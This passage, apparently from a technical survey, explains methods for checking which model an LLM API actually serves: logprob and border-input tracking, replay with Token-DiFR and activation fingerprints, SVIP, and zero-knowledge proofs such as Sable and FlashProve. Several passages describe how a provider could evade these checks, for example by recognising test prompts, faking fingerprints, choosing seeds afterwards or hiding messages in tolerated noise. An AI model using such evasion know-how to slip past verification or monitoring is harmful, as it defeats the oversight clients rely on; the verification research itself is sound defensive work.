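To track one endpoint over time, an auditor needs a test that is sensitive to small changes and cheap enough to repeat every hour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" as a prompt, request one token of output and record the logprobs of the most likely tokens. Fine-tuning and quantization typically alter weights throughout a model, so they should change these logprobs even when the prompt is meaningless.

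The logprobs fluctuate between identical requests because of nondeterminism, so the auditor averages them. Let āᵢ be the average logprob of token i in an earlier batch of requests and b̄ᵢ its average in a later batch. The test statistic is the mean difference over the m tokens observed:

S = (1/m) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

A permutation test on S then gives the p-value.

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models by fine-tuning them, adding noise or deleting weights. They report each method's AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher test score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Logprob tracking had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. At GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly checks would cost 14 cents with logprob tracking and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

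The test could detect a single step of full fine-tuning on one example. LoRA fine-tuning was much harder to detect with every method tested. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of full fine-tuning.

Chauvin and colleagues then tracked 189 live endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. 34 of them affected models with public weights, which clients might expect to be especially stable. When the team asked four providers about some of the changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. The logprobs do not identify the cause either, because new weights and new server software can both shift them.

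The method's main limitation is access. Only 23 percent of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned logprobs.

### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, describes a way to get similar sensitivity from text alone. The method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more tokens tie for the highest logit. It runs the model on these prompts at the lowest available temperature, where a tiny change in the weights can decide which token the model outputs.

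Suppose after some prompt the token "yes" has a logit of 3.001 and "no" has 3.000, and no other token comes close. At temperature T = 1, the probability of "yes" is 0.50025. If a slight change in the weights lowers the logit of "yes" to 2.999, its probability falls to 0.49975, and an auditor would need millions of samples to detect the difference. At T = 0.001, the same change reduces the probability of "yes" from 0.73 to 0.27, which an auditor could detect with a few dozen samples.

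For most prompts, one token has a clearly higher logit than the others. If the top two logits are 3 and 2, a change of 0.002 has no visible effect at low temperature, because the model produces the leading token practically every time before and after the change.

Chauvin and colleagues express this contrast as a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR² = (1/T²) hᵀ Jᵀ Σ(p) J h

Here h is the direction in which the weights change, J describes how each logit responds to each weight, and Σ(p) = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the covariance matrix of a random draw from the token probabilities p. With only two tokens, the formula simplifies to

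SNR² = g² p(1 − p) / T²

where p is now the probability of one of the tokens and g is the rate at which the gap between the logits changes as the weights move. The number of samples needed to detect a small change is inversely proportional to SNR². The table gives SNR² for g = 1.

| Temperature | Logits 0.001 apart | Logits 1 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 2,494 | practically 0 |
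| 0.001 | about 197,000 | practically 0 |

Lowering the temperature T increases the signal through the factor 1/T², but if one token leads, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially and eventually outweighs that increase. In an exact tie, p stays at one half, so the signal keeps growing. Chauvin and colleagues prove that this results in a *phase transition*. As T approaches 0, SNR² goes to zero if a single token has the highest logit and, for almost every direction of change, to infinity if two or more tokens share it. Logits 0.001 apart stop behaving like a tie when T is low enough, and at T = 0.0001 the value in the table would be back down to about 4,500.

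Computers round numbers, which can create exact ties that would almost never occur between real numbers. In a common 16-bit format, numbers near 3 are about 0.016 apart, so 3.001 and 3.000 are stored as the same number. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ties they observed to this kind of rounding and to nondeterminism between runs.

First, the auditor sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer, called border inputs. For most commercial endpoints, 1,500 requests were enough to find one. The auditor then samples each chosen prompt 50 times to record the reference distribution.

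In the detection stage, the auditor sends each of five border inputs three times and compares the answers with the reference. One prompt is not enough, because if two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same token all three times in a quarter of cases. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about one in a thousand, so an endpoint that now gives three identical answers to each prompt has almost certainly changed.

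B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 on altered versions of nine open models, and a year of hourly checks cost $2.20. The best earlier black-box method, a low-temperature form of Model Equality Testing, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. Logprob tracking is cheaper and somewhat more accurate than B3IT, but it requires an API that returns logprobs.

Chauvin and colleagues also searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, which covered 78 models from 34 providers, and found at least one on 78 percent of the endpoints. They had excluded expensive endpoints, so the figure may not hold for the leading proprietary models. The method requires a low temperature, and some of these models ignore the temperature setting. It failed on two endpoints because the API hid the reasoning, including the first token the model produced.

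In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. One occurred when Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion weights, according to the company's changelog.

If a provider fine-tuned a backdoor into a model after the auditor recorded the reference, either form of tracking might well reveal a change even if no test prompt contained the trigger, but it would not show what the change was. A provider could evade both by recognising the test requests, which stand out because few ordinary customers send such short prompts every hour.

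### Faults that the provider missed

An honest provider can also serve degraded answers for weeks without knowing it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025.

On August 5, Anthropic's systems began sending about 0.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on August 29 to how the company spread traffic across its servers raised that share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on August 31. The other two faults dated from late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other came from a compiler bug that could exclude the most likely token from selection.

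Although Anthropic had the weights, the server logs and its own benchmarks, it opened an investigation only in late August, after user complaints had mounted. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The complaints were confusing because many users saw nothing wrong, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where the model had done badly. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but outsiders cannot confirm that from the model's answers.

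The methods in this section would probably have missed the routing fault in its early weeks too. On B3IT's trial schedule of 15 samples a day, an auditor would have received one misrouted answer about every eight days. Even the worst hour's misrouting rate, 16 percent, is near the bottom of the range that KBF could detect in simulations. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. An auditor whose requests landed on a healthy server could have kept getting normal answers while other customers did not.

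## Replaying the computation

The tests described so far use questions sent by the auditor, which a provider may treat differently from ordinary traffic. An auditor who holds the weights can instead check answers that customers have already received. In a *replay*, the auditor runs the agreed model on a recorded request and checks whether the model would have given the recorded answer.

Replaying the computation leaves the provider much less freedom than comparing distributions does. Model Equality Testing and the rank test accept any batch of answers with the right statistics, and a great many batches qualify. But a server computes the random numbers it uses for sampling by a fixed procedure from a starting number, called the *seed*. In principle, the weights, prompt, settings and seed together determine exactly one answer.

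The auditor can replay a small random sample. If a provider diverts 10 percent of requests, a sample of 50 has a 99.5 percent chance of containing at least one diverted request. Replaying an answer also takes less computing than generating it. The provider had to finish each token before starting the next, but the auditor already has the full text and can run the model over all of it in one pass.

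### Why two honest runs differ

Because computers round after each operation, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in a common 16-bit format. If the computer adds from left to right, the first two cancel and the result is 1. If it adds the last two first, it gets −65,503, which the format can't represent, so it rounds to −65,504 and the final result is 0.

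A forward pass consists largely of long sums. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a typical forward pass contains no step that depends on which GPU core finishes first, and that multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU repeatedly gives identical bits each time. The analysis therefore rejects a popular explanation for nondeterminism, which is that a GPU's many cores add their results in the unpredictable order in which they finish.

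According to the analysis, the results vary because of other customers' requests. A server processes several requests together in a *batch*, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Each operation runs in a *kernel*, a small GPU program, and for speed the kernels divide the work differently at different batch sizes. With a large batch, one core may add up all the products for a request. With a small batch, several cores may each add up a part and then combine their results, so the server computes (a + b) + (c + d) instead of ((a + b) + c) + d.

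These rounding differences can change the text. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a model with public weights, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. It gave 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of the 1,000 responses placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so answers that differ in one place tend to keep diverging.

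### Making the replay exact

*Batch-invariant* kernels add numbers in the same order at every batch size. Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical answers with these kernels, but they slowed the server. On one GPU, a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with the normal kernels and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that the popular serving programs vLLM and SGLang have since adopted the approach.

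Newer systems try to reduce the overhead. LLM-42 generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, recomputes them in batches of a fixed shape and backtracks if the results disagree. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to control the shapes in which kernels run, and reports 15 to 324 percent more throughput than batch-invariant inference. Factors other than batch size also cause variation. *Vosti* (2026) also varied how production systems split long prompts and reuse stored results, and found mismatched logits.

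The provider can also keep its fast kernels and record enough about each run for the auditor to repeat it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reproduced ordinary runs bit for bit this way and emulated several types of NVIDIA GPU in software. The rounding errors are then useful evidence because they are characteristic of the hardware and software that produced them.

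Badash and colleagues studied the hardware part of the problem by reconstructing the exact arithmetic of Tensor Cores, the circuits that multiply matrices in NVIDIA's GPUs. This arithmetic is only partly documented. They gave the circuits large numbers that cancel out, together with one tiny number, and checked whether the tiny number remained in the result. They found that GPUs of the Ampere generation add the running total and the first eight of 16 products, then add the other eight. The newer Hopper generation adds all 16 at once and keeps one more bit. Both cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

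The Hawkeye simulator applies these rules on an ordinary CPU. Its results matched the GPU's bit for bit on 100,000 random products of 16-by-16 matrices. An auditor therefore needs to know which type of GPU the provider used, but does not need to have one. This method also does not slow down the provider's own computation.

The simulation is slow. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns each took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor. At that speed, the matrix products for a text of 4,096 tokens in a model with eight billion weights would take roughly six hours. That may be tolerable for a few sampled requests. Badash and colleagues have not yet built the simulator into a complete model, and it doesn't cover the implementation details of *attention*, the operation that relates the tokens of a text to one another.

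Exact replay makes disputes simple to settle. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service where independent parties rerun disputed requests and check whether the outputs are identical. If honest runs could differ by even one bit, the parties would have to agree on how much difference to accept.

### Token-DiFR

Many providers use several kinds of GPU and their own kernels, so auditors often have to accept some numerical noise. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a method for this situation called Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference". It uses the way most serving software samples tokens, the *Gumbel-max trick*. For every token i in the vocabulary, the server draws a random number gᵢ from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and computes

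vᵢ = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the token's logit and T is the temperature. The server outputs the token with the highest total v. Over many draws, each token comes up in proportion to its probability, but a given seed always produces the same noise.

The audit has five steps:

1. The client sends a request with a seed, and the provider returns an answer.
2. The auditor runs the agreed model once over the prompt and the complete answer, and obtains the logits at every position. The provider's own tokens serve as the context, so one early difference does not spoil the rest of the comparison.
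3. At each position, the auditor recreates the noise from the seed and finds the token with the highest total. This token, t̂, is the reference prediction.
4. The auditor scores the provider's token t\* by how far its total falls short: δ = v(t̂) − v(t\*). The score is zero if the tokens agree. A cap on δ keeps a few extreme values from dominating.
5. The auditor averages the scores over many tokens and flags the provider if the average exceeds a threshold set from runs known to be honest.

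Take the refund message from earlier, where the model has to continue "within five" at T = 1. Suppose the seed produces the following noise:

| Token | Auditor's logit | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| business | 3.00 | −0.40 | 2.60 |
| working | 2.00 | 0.55 | 2.55 |
| days | 0.00 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The reference prediction is "business", so a provider that returned it gets a score of 0. "Working" gets 0.05, and an honest server might have returned it, since rounding differences of a few hundredths in the logits would put it ahead of "business". "Days" gets 1.40, which rounding is unlikely to explain. Without the seed, the auditor could not object to any of the three, because the model gives even "days" a probability of 4 percent.

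Suppose the provider secretly runs a quantized copy with logits of 2.9, 2.1 and 0.1. With the same noise, the totals are 2.50, 2.65 and 1.30, so the copy returns "working". The auditor computes a score of 0.05, the same as for the honest server with a rounding difference. For most other draws of the noise, the copy and the original would choose the same token and the score would be 0. The auditor therefore needs many tokens to tell quantization from rounding differences.

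Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98 percent of tokens match exactly when the provider is honest, though in their detailed results the rate ranges from 95 to nearly 100 percent, depending on the model and setup. With 4-bit quantization, 92 or 93 percent still match, but the mismatches are larger. For Llama 3.1 8B, the 99th-percentile token score was 1.04 under 4-bit quantization and practically 0 in honest runs.

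The table gives the AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. The cache in the "8-bit cache" column holds intermediate results for earlier tokens, which a provider can compress to save memory.

| Tokens examined | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
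| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

An AUC above 0.999 after 300 tokens means a few paragraphs are enough to detect 4-bit quantization. Karvonen and colleagues also detected 8-bit weights, which the rank test mostly missed, within a few thousand tokens. The small temperature change was hard to detect because the honest runs came from different GPUs and varied a good deal. When the auditor used the same GPU type and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect this change too.

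The shared seed also stops a provider from hiding quantization by lowering the temperature. Without a seed, an auditor who holds the weights can still compute how probable the provider's tokens were on average. Karvonen and colleagues defeated this simpler test by lowering a quantized model's temperature until its average matched the original model's. The test then did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the quantization.

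An ordinary average of the scores can miss rare faults. In one simulation, the server ignored the logits for 1 percent of tokens and picked one of the two most likely tokens at random. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ordinary average did not separate this fault from the normal noise of an honest server. Karvonen and colleagues detected it every time with 10,000 tokens when they counted only the most extreme 0.01 percent of scores. They recommend running several such averages in parallel because no single one suits every fault.

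### Audits with and without the provider's help

At temperature 0 the noise term disappears, so the auditor needs no seed and no help from the provider. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's resembled those of an 8-bit version, as the company advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of their deviation, so their scores are not evidence of worse service.

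A dishonest provider could serve the genuine model at temperature 0 and a cheaper one at all other settings. To audit ordinary traffic, the client needs an API that accepts a seed, and the auditor needs to know the provider's exact sampling procedure. vLLM meets both conditions because its code is public.

Providers also use *speculative decoding*, where a small model proposes several tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. Karvonen and colleagues outline a way to replay one version of this but have not tested it. Their method would require the provider to record how each token was produced.

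### Fingerprints of the activations

When two models choose the same token, Token-DiFR cannot distinguish them at that position, although the activations behind the choice may differ. A provider could send its activations along with the answer, but they take up too much space. For Llama 3.1 8B, the last layer's activations for 32 tokens fill 262 kilobytes.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to 258 bytes. The provider keeps only the largest activations (128 in the standard version), because rounding errors affect small values more. It then applies a *locality-sensitive* hash, so that similar activations give results that the auditor can compare. An ordinary cryptographic hash would not work, because changing one bit of the input produces a completely different hash.

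Storing each activation's position and value would take more space than storing the values alone. TOPLOC avoids this by storing the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all of these points. For example, if the largest activations are 9 at position 2 and 6 at position 5, the polynomial is the straight line y = 11 − x, and the provider sends only 11 and −1.

The auditor replays the text and finds the largest activations independently. If they are again at positions 2 and 5, the line gives the provider's values, 9 and 6, which the auditor compares with its own. If the provider ran another model, the auditor's largest activations might be at positions 3 and 8, where the line gives 8 and 3. These will probably not match the auditor's values.

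The actual polynomial has 128 coefficients of two bytes each. The encoding uses modular arithmetic on whole numbers to prevent rounding errors. The auditor compares the order of magnitude and the leading digits of each pair of values, and rejects the answer if too many orders of magnitude differ or the digits are too far apart.

Ong and colleagues changed the model, the prompt or the numerical precision in experiments with three models, and report no errors. Karvonen and colleagues object that the method's single threshold for all models fails to detect small changes such as quantization. The fingerprints seem to contain enough information to detect such changes, because Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit quantization from them after fitting a threshold to each model.

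The two teams also differ on how much faster replay is than generation. Karvonen and colleagues cite a typical factor of three to five. The TOPLOC preprint claims a factor of up to 100, but the abstract of the published version says only "significantly faster".

Activation-DiFR, the second method from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses all activations instead of selecting the largest. The provider and the auditor use a shared seed to create the same random matrix P, which has few rows and thousands of columns. The provider multiplies its activations a by this matrix and sends the short result, f = Pa. The auditor does the same with its own activations â and measures the distance between the results:

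d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖

A random projection of this kind approximately preserves distances, so activations that are far apart usually stay far apart after compression. With only two tokens, the method detected 4-bit quantization of Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC above 0.999. It needed 25 to 75 percent less data than TOPLOC to reach the same accuracy.

Neither kind of fingerprint shows that the model wrote the text. A provider could generate the answer with a cheap model and then run the genuine model over it once to compute a valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would cost as much as generating the answer with the genuine model. But by their figures, processing a finished text is three to five times faster than generating one, so the provider might still save money. They recommend combining the fingerprints with Token-DiFR, which checks the choice of tokens.

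### SVIP: checking without a rerun

Clients who cannot run a large model can have a platform they trust prepare the check. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) has the provider return a compressed version of its last-layer activations for the prompt, about four kilobytes. The platform trains a small network in advance to answer a simple question from these activations, such as which words appear in the prompt. The network works only with activations from the agreed model. The client runs it on the provider's data in less than a hundredth of a second and compares the result with the prompt.

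A provider can easily cheat the simplest form of the scheme if it knows the network and the question. It searches for numbers that produce the right result without running any language model. Sun and colleagues succeeded with this attack 99.9 percent of the time. SVIP therefore adds a secret the provider does not know. Ong and colleagues point out that a provider might obtain such a secret by signing up as a client, and that the platform has to retrain the network from time to time.

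In tests with five models, SVIP wrongly rejected an honest provider's answer 3.5 percent of the time on average and accepted one from a smaller model less than 3 percent of the time. A client can make both errors very rare by combining the results of 30 queries. But the substitutes were all much smaller than the agreed models, so these figures do not show that SVIP would detect quantization. The returned activations are also computed from the prompt, not the answer, so they are only indirect evidence of which model wrote the answer.

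### What a replay can miss

Any test that tolerates honest noise can also miss small deviations. Karvonen and colleagues ran the unaltered Qwen3-30B-A3B with a different serving program, Hugging Face's, and its average Token-DiFR score was 0.06, higher than the 4-bit version's 0.05. They reasonably left these runs out of their main honest pool, but this means the test's power depends on which set-ups the auditor accepts. Cankaya warns that a provider could use the tolerated differences to hide messages in its answers, and advocates exact replay for this reason.

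Rare manipulation is hard to catch by random sampling. If an insider alters ten answers out of ten million and the auditor replays 1 percent of all requests, the sample has about a 10 percent chance of including an altered answer. A backdoor in the agreed weights passes every replay, as it passes a comparison of outputs. To find out how the backdoor got there, an auditor would have to examine the training, where they can also replay individual steps.

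The records must be trustworthy too. The 2026 conference version of *DiFR* describes checking any logged request after the fact, but a provider that writes the log could enter a different prompt or answer. Clients can compare the log with their own copies, except for any instructions that the provider added to the prompt. Without those instructions, even a correctly computed answer may fail the replay.

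The seed needs the same protection. A provider that can choose the seed afterwards could try different ones until the replay yields the answer it wants. This takes about four attempts on average for a one-word answer with a probability of 26 percent, but it is practically impossible for a long text. The client can prevent this by choosing the seed. Alternatively, when the provider receives the request, it can publish a *commitment*, a short cryptographic value, such as a hash, that fixes the seed without revealing it.

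Above all, replay requires someone outside the provider's control to hold the weights. This rules it out for clients of GPT, Gemini and Claude, and for the support firm with its private fine-tuned model. If the firm had fine-tuned a model with public weights and received the LoRA adapter, it could apply the adapter to those weights and replay its own requests.

A provider that keeps its model's weights secret can replay its own traffic. Doing so might have revealed Anthropic's compiler bug sooner, but outsiders would have to trust the provider's report of the result. An auditor could run the replay inside protected hardware that keeps the weights secret. *IMMACULATE* (2026) instead requires the provider to prove cryptographically, for randomly chosen requests, how far its answers deviate from the claimed model.

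## Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

A provider that keeps its weights secret can still give outsiders evidence about what it computed. It can attach a mathematical proof to an answer, or run the model inside hardware that reports which software it has loaded. Either way, the provider first has to commit to a particular set of weights.

### Committing to the weights

Before serving a model, the provider publishes a hash of the model's weights. Hashing is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of weights with the same hash. If the provider later changes even one weight, its evidence will no longer match the published hash.

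Proof systems usually build the hash as a *Merkle tree*. The provider splits the weights into blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes the results in pairs until only one value, the root, remains. To open one block out of a million, the provider sends the block and the 20 hashes that connect it to the root. The auditor recomputes the root from these and compares it with the published one.

If the weights are public, anyone can compute the root from the published checkpoint. If they are secret, a plain hash does not reveal them, but it lets an outsider test a guess, for example that a supposedly proprietary model is a copy of a public one. The provider can prevent this by mixing random numbers into the commitment. It must also publish the same commitment to everyone, because otherwise it could serve each client a different model with a matching hash.

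### Proving a forward pass

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets an auditor verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. Here the statement is that the committed weights, applied to a given prompt, produce a given answer.

The provider writes the forward pass as equations between whole numbers, in which every weight, activation and intermediate sum is a variable. For example, multiplying two activations by two weights and adding the results gives the equation y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The provider commits to the values of all the variables and then proves that they satisfy every equation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a recent proof system of this kind. For a text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion weights, the provider commits to about 600 billion values.

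Checking the equations one by one would take as long as running the model. But most of the arithmetic in a forward pass consists of matrix products, and *Freivalds' algorithm*, from the 1970s, checks a product with far less work than computing it. Suppose the provider claims that AB = C, where a semicolon separates the rows:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

The auditor picks a random vector, say r = (1, 3), and compares A(Br) with Cr:

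Br = (5 + 18, 7 + 24) = (23, 31)

A(Br) = (23 + 62, 69 + 124) = (85, 193)

Cr = (19 + 66, 43 + 150) = (85, 193)

The results agree. If the provider had written 51 instead of 50 in C, Cr would be (85, 196) and the auditor would reject the claim. The auditor would miss this error with the vector (1, 0), which multiplies the wrong entry by zero. If each entry of r has q possible values, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/q. Solberg's system, Sable, draws such random numbers from about 2¹²⁴ values.

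Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices by the ordinary method takes 69 billion multiplications. The check takes three matrix-vector products, or about 50 million multiplications.

If B contains secret weights, the auditor cannot compute Br. The *sumcheck protocol* solves this problem. The auditor picks another random vector, say l = (2, 1), and uses it to combine the two entries of Cr into one number, 2 × 85 + 193 = 363. If C is correct, this number is also the sum of two products, because lA = (5, 8) and Br = (23, 31):

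5 × 23 + 8 × 31 = 363

The provider takes the straight line through 5 and 8, f(t) = 5 + 3t, and the one through 23 and 31, g(t) = 23 + 8t. The two terms of the sum are f(0)g(0) and f(1)g(1). The provider multiplies the lines and sends the auditor the result, h(t) = 115 + 109t + 24t². The auditor checks that h(0) + h(1) = 363 and picks a random t, say 2. Now the provider only has to show that f(2)g(2) equals h(2), which is true because f(2)g(2) = 11 × 39 = 429 and h(2) = 429.

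One round has reduced a claim about two products to a claim about one. Each round halves the number of terms, so matrices of size 4,096 need 12 rounds. At the end, the auditor needs one number from B, a weighted sum of all its entries, which is 39 here. The provider supplies this number and proves that it agrees with the commitment. The number from A, 11, depends on the activations, so the provider justifies it from the previous layer in the same way, and continues layer by layer back to the prompt.

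The auditor does not have to take part in the rounds. In the standard Fiat–Shamir method, the provider derives the random numbers by hashing everything it has sent so far, so it cannot know them before committing to its claims.

Each weighted sum reveals a little about the weights, so a zero-knowledge system also hides these values behind random masks. Sable omits the masks. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would be enough to reconstruct the weights, and recommends Sable for models with public weights.

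### Why rounding and softmax are expensive

Proof systems calculate modulo a prime number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. If the prime were 7, then 9 and 2 would count as the same number, and a provider could substitute one for the other. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion. Some sums in a language model come close to that, so every equation needs additional bounds to keep its values below the prime.

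Rounding can't be written directly as addition and multiplication, so the provider has to prove it indirectly. To show that 83 divided by 16 is 5 when rounded down, the provider shows that 83 = 16 × 5 + 3 and that the remainder is between 0 and 15. Without the limit on the remainder, it could claim a result of 4 with a remainder of 19. The provider proves the limit by looking up the remainder in a table of allowed values, and must also prove the lookup. Sable needs 108 billion lookups for a text of 4,096 tokens.

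Softmax, the formula that turns scores into probabilities, needs an exponential for every score, followed by a division. Models use it to choose the next token and in attention, where each layer scores pairs of tokens. A text of 512 tokens has 262,144 such pairs, and a layer scores them many times in parallel. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs for training, breaks down the proving time for a forward pass through each of four models with just over a billion weights. Softmax took 56 to 64 percent of the total, which was 41 to 59 seconds, while multiplying by the weight matrices took 4 to 6 seconds.

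### Proving times in 2026

In 2024, zkLLM needed more than 13 minutes to prove a forward pass through a model with 13 billion weights. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presented a faster method for much smaller models. Solberg reports that it proves a forward pass through GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on a CPU. The table gives Solberg's figures for the newest systems.

| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens | Proving time | Hides the weights |
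|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2 13B | A100 | 2,048 | 803 s | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 92.5 s | No |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 | 397.5 s | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | H100 | 24 × 1,024 | 223 s | Yes |

Per weight and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM. Some of that gain comes from a newer GPU, and zkLLM also does the extra work of hiding the weights.

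Anthropic published FlashProve in November 2026, with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Its test model, a *mixture of experts*, uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for any one token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the provider takes 39 minutes to make a commitment that covers about 16 million requests, and that a client can check the proof for one request, which is about 19 megabytes, in 21 seconds on a single CPU thread. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

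Proving still takes far more computation than inference. FlashProve took about 72 times as much GPU time as the ordinary serving program vLLM, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same model in Solberg's serving software, and about 90 times as long as running an 8-bit version in standard software. At rental prices, a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. The proof is 135 megabytes, which may be acceptable for an occasional audit but hardly for every chat message.

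Other published numbers need some caution. The start-up Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second, but Infobae notes that the company has not released its code. *NanoZK* (2026) measured small components and extrapolated to a model the size of GPT-2. Speed also varies widely between systems. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), the DeepProve system took 526 seconds on 32 CPU threads to prove a 16-token run of GPT-2 Large, which has fewer than a billion weights.

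### Differences between the proved and the served model

Sable and FlashProve produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, but providers normally serve models with floating-point arithmetic. The two versions often choose different tokens. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from an ordinary floating-point version of FlashProve's test model matched the whole-number version's preferred token at every position. An honest provider running normal software would therefore fail a check that required every token to match.

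The provider can avoid this by serving the whole-number version to its customers. Solberg wrote software that serves a whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B. When handling 32 requests at once, it generates tokens at 79 percent of the speed of an 8-bit floating-point version. The whole-number model's highest-ranked token matches the original's at 86 percent of positions. The loss in quality may still be small, because whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test.

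Proofs also differ in how much of a reply they cover. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most likely next token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. A looser, optional check covers every token of a reply. Neither covers random sampling, and a reply that the provider cut short passes as complete. Sable proves every token, as well as the random choices and the decision to stop.

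The FlashProve protocol has a security proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The fast program for checking FlashProve proofs has no such proof, though it agreed with a slower Lean version on every test. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly, and an error in the checking program could let a false proof through.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes to leave the provider's floating-point software unchanged. The provider records intermediate results and then proves, for a random sample of operations, that they are correct within normal rounding error. If a share σ of the computation is bad, k samples include a bad operation with a probability of

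1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

Under Fiat–Shamir, the provider chooses the sample by hashing its own records, so it could alter the records slightly and try again until it gets a favourable sample. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. If half the computation is bad, 105 samples all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, and even after 2⁶⁴ attempts the provider's chance of avoiding detection is about one in two trillion.

The default settings use 105 samples for each of three kinds of check and allow a provider to skip just under half of the work. Lowering that limit to 10 percent would require 2,073 samples in total instead of 315, and proving would take about 6.6 times as long. In the main test, one proof took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion weights. Song has not yet completed the argument that this version hides the model's weights.

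Two other teams save time by proving only part of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) scales to a 70-billion-weight Llama model by proving randomly chosen layers, though most of its timings come from single runs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the provider open a small sample of activations and the weights that connect them. The client can check this in 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for a zkLLM proof. However, each check reveals a few of the secret weights to the client and misses errors outside the sample.

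### IMMACULATE: proving a random sample of requests

A provider can also save work by proving only a few of its answers in full. *IMMACULATE* does this, assuming that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10 percent of requests.

The provider commits to a full-precision version of its model. It serves requests with normal software, records the logits used to choose each token, and returns a commitment to those logits with the answer. For the largest open models, the records take up about one kilobyte per token. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's, waits for the answer, then identifies itself and demands a proof. By then the provider can no longer change the answer or the records.

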